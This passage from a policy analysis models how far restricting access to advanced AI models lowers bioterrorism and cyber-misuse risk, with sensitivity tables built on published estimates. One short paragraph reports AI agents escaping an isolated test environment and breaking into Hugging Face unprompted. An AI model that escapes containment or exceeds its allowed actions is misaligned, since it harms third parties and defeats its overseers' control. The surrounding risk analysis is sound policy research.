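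No reliable estimate of C exists. It is above zero even with open access, because developers use their newest models before anyone else does. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center for Justice), argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". Restricting access for people outside the company does not address those uses.

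Governments can concentrate access too. In *Locked Down*, Leicht writes that American officials are limiting the best models to trusted partners and shifting control over AI policy to intelligence agencies. He thinks the security risks are real and does not think the officials are malicious, but he fears that power will become concentrated anyway. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that even a licensing agency would concentrate too much power over such a general technology, though he also rejects leaving the companies alone.

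Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their best systems with several independent parties. A developer could do this and still keep terrorists out by admitting only rival companies, auditors and academics, perhaps a few thousand people. These groups would also need enough computing power to test the system properly. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns in *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) that only people with access to models and chips can do the research needed to hold AI companies to account.

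### Harm that no user intended

Some dangerous acts by AI systems involve no malicious user. According to Broadband Breakfast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so admitting fewer users would not have prevented the break-in.

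## Which assumptions change the answer most?

A restriction lowers the yearly risk from B + U to B + q × U, so while it works, the total risk falls by a factor of

(B + U)/(B + q × U)

B is the risk without the system, U is the risk the system adds under open access, and q is the share of U that remains after access is restricted, because some attackers keep or regain access. In Righetti's scenario, B is 0.162% a year and U is 0.973 percentage points. If q is 1%, restricting access reduces the total risk by a factor of 6.6.

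Once attackers can get an equivalent system elsewhere, after a lag of T years, the yearly risk returns to B + U. Over a horizon of H years, the factor is therefore

H(B + U)/[T(B + q × U) + (H − T)(B + U)]

With a six-month lag and a five-year horizon, it drops from 6.6 to 1.09. Both formulas leave out the harm done when defenders lose access and the risk, C, that the people who control the system misuse it.

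### One input at a time

The table's first row assumes a q of 1% and a lag longer than five years. Each later row changes one assumption, with two exceptions. The row in which AI makes success 1.42 times as likely also assumes that AI leads no additional people to try, and the second-last row combines a short lag with better defences. Each risk is the sum of five yearly risks (own calculation).

| Change | Five-year risk, open access | Five-year risk, restricted | Factor | Percentage points removed |
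|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 0.86% | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| q is 0.1% | 5.7% | 0.82% | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| q is 10% | 5.7% | 1.3% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Baseline risk is twice as high | 6.5% | 1.7% | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| AI does not lead more people to try | 3.4% | 0.84% | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| AI makes success in the laboratory only 1.42 times as likely, and nobody is more likely to try | 1.2% | 0.81% | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Equivalent system after two years | 5.7% | 3.8% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
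| Equivalent system after six months | 5.7% | 5.2% | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| Equivalent system after six months, but defences built by then halve the added risk | 5.7% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Defences halve every attacker's chance of success from the start, with or without the restriction | 2.8% | 0.43% | 6.6 | 2.4 |

The lag affects the factor most, followed by the uplift. Vetting matters less. Lowering q from 10% to 1% raises the factor from 4.4 to 6.6, but lowering q further to 0.1% raises the factor only to 7.0, because almost all the remaining risk is baseline risk.

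The two rows on defences differ because the restriction causes the improvement only in the first. In the second, B and U both halve, so the factor stays at 6.6, but the restriction removes less risk in absolute terms.

Changing one input at a time can hide how inputs combine. In Righetti's test for STEM graduates, raising the laboratory success rate alone to 10% kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the attack rate alone to one per million kept expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000, because the two rates multiply. Problems with a restriction can also combine. With an uplift of 1.42 and a six-month lag, a restriction lowers the five-year risk by only 3% (own calculation).

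An analyst who is unsure about the lag should average the risks, not the factors. If T is equally likely to be six months or at least five years, the two factors average 3.8, but the five-year risk under the restriction averages 3.0%, which is only 1.9 times lower than under open access (own calculation). The reduction is this small because most of the remaining risk comes from the case with the short lag.

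### Why the attack rate cancels

The attack rate is the least certain input, but it is not in the table because it hardly affects the factor. If every group is ten times as likely to attack, with or without AI, then B and U are both ten times higher. The factor becomes (10B + 10U)/(10B + 10qU), and the tens cancel. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of people an epidemic kills also cancel, as long as both are the same for everyone and AI does not change them.

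This works only while the risks are small. The next table shows the probability of at least one epidemic in a year when all of Righetti's attack rates are multiplied by the same number and q is 1%. The last column assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic (own calculation).

| Attack rate compared with the central estimate | Yearly probability, open access | Yearly probability, restricted | Factor | Expected deaths averted a year |
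|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.11% | 0.017% | 6.6 | 2,400 |
| The same | 1.1% | 0.17% | 6.6 | 24,000 |
| 10 times | 11% | 1.7% | 6.3 | 240,000 |
| 100 times | 68% | 16% | 4.3 | 2.4 million |

The factor falls in the last row because the risk under open access has begun to saturate. A rate 100 times the central estimate is extreme but within the range of answers in Williams and colleagues' survey.

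The number of deaths averted does not cancel, and whether a restriction is worth its cost depends on it. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US government's emergency agency. At his central attack rates, the restriction averts about $210 billion of harm a year. If it costs $50 billion a year in lost legitimate use, it is clearly worthwhile. At a tenth of those rates, it averts $21 billion and isn't worthwhile (own calculation; the $50 billion cost is invented). The factor is 6.6 in both cases, so a government can't use it to determine whether the restriction is worthwhile.

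A low attack rate can also reduce a restriction's benefit as much as a short lag does. Either a tenfold lower rate or a six-month lag cuts the risk removed over five years from 4.8 to 0.48 percentage points, but only the lag changes the factor by which the restriction lowers the risk.

### Attack rates that do not cancel

The cancelling fails if AI makes people more likely to attack, because that raises U but not B. Righetti assumes that AI doubles the attack rate of everyone without a biology PhD. Without that assumption, the factor in the first table falls from 6.6 to 4.1.

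It also fails if only one group's estimate is wrong. Righetti's 90% credible interval for biology PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year. At the lower end, a random hundredfold cut in access lowers the total yearly risk by a factor of about 15, and at the upper end by a factor of only 2.6 (own calculation). Biology PhDs account for most of the baseline, and AI only doubles their chance of success in the laboratory, so a higher attempt rate among them raises B by a larger proportion than U.

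However, the restriction prevents more epidemics at the upper end, where it lowers the annual probability of an epidemic by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.86 at the lower end. It saves more than twice as many lives when biologists are dangerous, although it seems to work better when they are harmless if judged by the factor alone.

How much harm each group does per attack matters in the same way. Righetti assumes the same average death toll for molecular biology PhDs and STEM graduates, but one of Righetti's reviewers thought the PhDs could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm. Suppose an epidemic started by a biology PhD killed 100 times as many people as one started by anyone else. A random hundredfold cut in access would then halve expected deaths, while restricting the model to biology PhDs would lower them by only about 3% (own calculation).

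### How other estimates compare

Righetti paid eleven reviewers to spend about five hours using his model, but they could depart from its result in their final estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker was 0.1% without advanced AI and 0.6% with it. For the six experts in the group, the medians were 0.2% and 0.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, by Williams and colleagues, covered a broader danger, any human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

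The last column of the table shows (B + U)/B, the factor by which the risk would fall if a restriction removed all the added risk (own calculation).

| Estimate | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI, no safeguards | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7.0 |
| His reviewers, median | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6.0 |
| His six experts, median | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.0 |
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | 0.3% | 1.25% to 1.5% | 4.2 to 5.0 |

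The risk with AI is about 1% a year in all four rows, and restricting access could lower the total by at most a factor of seven in any of them. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. Williams and colleagues include Righetti, although he writes that he did not know the survey's median when he made his own estimate. The reviewers had read his draft, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the five superforecasters among them for their good answers in its survey.

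The estimates also measure slightly different things. Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups, but he includes epidemics that kill as few as 10,000 people. He suggests that the survey's baseline is higher partly because it includes laboratory accidents. Restricting an AI system would do little to prevent most of those accidents, so including them lowers the largest possible factor without making the restriction less useful against terrorists.

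Individuals also disagreed much more than the medians show. For some inputs, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. The reviewers' median range spans about one order of magnitude for the number of people who could make a virus, two for the risk of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. With AI, their median range for deaths runs from 550 to 250,000 a year, a factor of about 450. Righetti found that the uncertainty within each group was much larger than the differences between the groups.

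The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, helps show how forecasters' risk estimates depend on uplift. After seeing the results of a 2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave novices little measurable help, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They also predicted that the likelihood of an outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

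Righetti's model gives almost the same answer. If people without a biology PhD become five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and nothing else changes, the yearly risk rises from 0.16% to 0.33%, or 2.0 times (own calculation). The increase is less than fivefold because most of the baseline risk comes from biology PhDs, whose skills do not change in this example. Even a perfect restriction could therefore only halve the total risk.

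### What the survey's safeguards would do

Williams and colleagues also asked experts how far safeguards would lower the risk. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert estimated that a set of safeguards would lower the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a factor of about three. Since the baseline is 0.3%, this implies that about 11% of the added risk would remain (own calculation). This figure is rough because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

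The safeguards in that survey require developers to keep the weights of frontier models private and to protect the models against attempts to get round their refusals. They also require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. The public could still use the models, so the survey did not test restricting them to a few vetted users. The 11% is therefore not an estimate of q, which depends on how well vetting keeps attackers out.

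Checks on DNA orders would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, which lowers B as well as q. If these checks alone reduced the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, half of the remaining 0.4% would be added risk, and about 21% of the original added risk would remain instead of 11% (own calculation with an invented effect). A developer who used the survey to predict the effect of its own access rules would therefore credit those rules with a reduction that came from DNA companies' checks.

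The assumption that weights must be kept private also excludes much of the problem of diffusion. The experts might have expected a much smaller benefit if other developers published the weights of equally capable models within months.

### Disagreements about structure

Righetti and his reviewers disagree mainly about inputs, since they used the same model. Two other papers divide up the risk differently.

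*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI assistant's safeguards keep its risk low enough. Its risk model multiplies the number of attempts a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the average damage of a success. The probability of success depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that AI changes the risk only by changing how long an attack takes.

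The number of attempts and the average damage cancel out of any ratio of two risks in this model, but they still determine whether the expected damage is below the developer's limit. They cancel exactly because the model measures expected damage rather than the probability of at least one attack, which levels off near 1 as attempts increase. The model also leaves out people who would attempt an attack only because AI had made it easier.

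Safeguards in this model only delay attackers, who must spend extra time getting round refusals and bans, and some give up before they finish. An attacker who needs three months with an unprotected AI system must persist for six if safeguards add another three. By Righetti's estimates, half of the people still trying after three months give up before six months, and three-quarters give up before a year. If nobody could succeed without the AI system, q would be about 50% with a three-month delay and about 25% with a nine-month delay (own calculation).

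A safeguard that only slowed attackers down would have to delay them for years to bring q down to 1%. The estimate assumes that attackers who persist always get the help they want, so it understates how well safeguards work if some attackers never find a way around them. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. Their printed formula for the risk without the assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.

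*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different hacking attacks, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars. AI can raise all four. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect in one model, and AI systems playing the part of experts estimated it in the other eight.

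The best AI systems at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models. If AI makes each of the four factors 1.5 times as large, expected damage becomes about 5.1 times as high. A safeguard that undid only one of these increases would leave expected damage 3.4 times as high as without AI, so 58% of the added damage would remain (own calculation with invented numbers). Excluding an attacker from the system undoes all four increases for that attacker, provided they have no other system to use.

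Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. Their results can therefore help estimate B + U but not q. As in biology, the hardest inputs to estimate are quantities. The experts disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success.

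These differences in structure matter less than some of the inputs. If Righetti's model held the number of attempts fixed, as Clymer and colleagues do, the factor would fall from 6.6 to 4.1. Shortening the lag to six months lowers the factor to 1.09. Neither the biology estimates nor the two models of misuse include a term for the lag, so a developer can learn little from their agreement about the size of the risk about how long a restriction would keep that risk down.

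### The case against numbers

Righetti cites a long dispute about whether this approach, which engineers developed for power stations and aircraft, suits terrorism. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, and publishing that rate doesn't raise it, but terrorists can change their methods after learning what defenders are worried about.

The evidence is also thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on whether AI could help people make biological weapons and found that the studies were early, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. Laboratory trials since then have given better evidence about uplift, but not about how many people would attack. A figure such as 1.05% a year can therefore look more precise than the evidence allows.

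Analysts using similar models can also reach opposite conclusions. Righetti cites Bunn and Mueller, who reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. Someone who already favours or opposes a restriction could choose an attack rate that supports their position.

Breaking a risk into steps can also bias the result. If an estimator gives each of six steps a 50% chance, the product is under 2%. But someone who completes the first step is probably more skilled and determined than average, so their chance at each later step may be much higher. If it is 80% for each of the other five, the product is 16% (own calculation). Righetti warned his reviewers about this and asked them for an overall estimate as well as one for each input, so that they could correct the model's result if it seemed wrong.

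The main reply is that developers and governments have to decide whether to restrict a system even if nobody writes down a number. A committee that calls the risk "serious but manageable" has also made an estimate, but nobody can check it. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree. In Righetti's survey, for example, several reviewers rejected his assumption that AI would raise the attack rate, and anyone can calculate how much of the result depends on it.

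This reply is a better reason to make estimates than to trust them. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now. The literature Righetti reviews recommends using simple models, consulting a representative range of experts, and describing the threat in writing alongside the figures.

Instead of choosing a single attack rate, a decision-maker can also ask how low the rate would have to be before a restriction stopped being worth its cost. Suppose a restriction costs $10 billion a year. With a q of 1%, no equivalent system and a value of $8.75 million per life, it breaks even at about one-twentieth of Righetti's attack rates (own calculation with an invented cost). Someone confident that the true rates are higher than that does not need a more exact estimate to judge the restriction worthwhile.

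If the rates for all three groups were one-thirtieth of Righetti's estimates, the restriction would avert about $7 billion of harm a year, which is less than it costs. One calculation in his appendix suggests that the rate for STEM graduates is that low.
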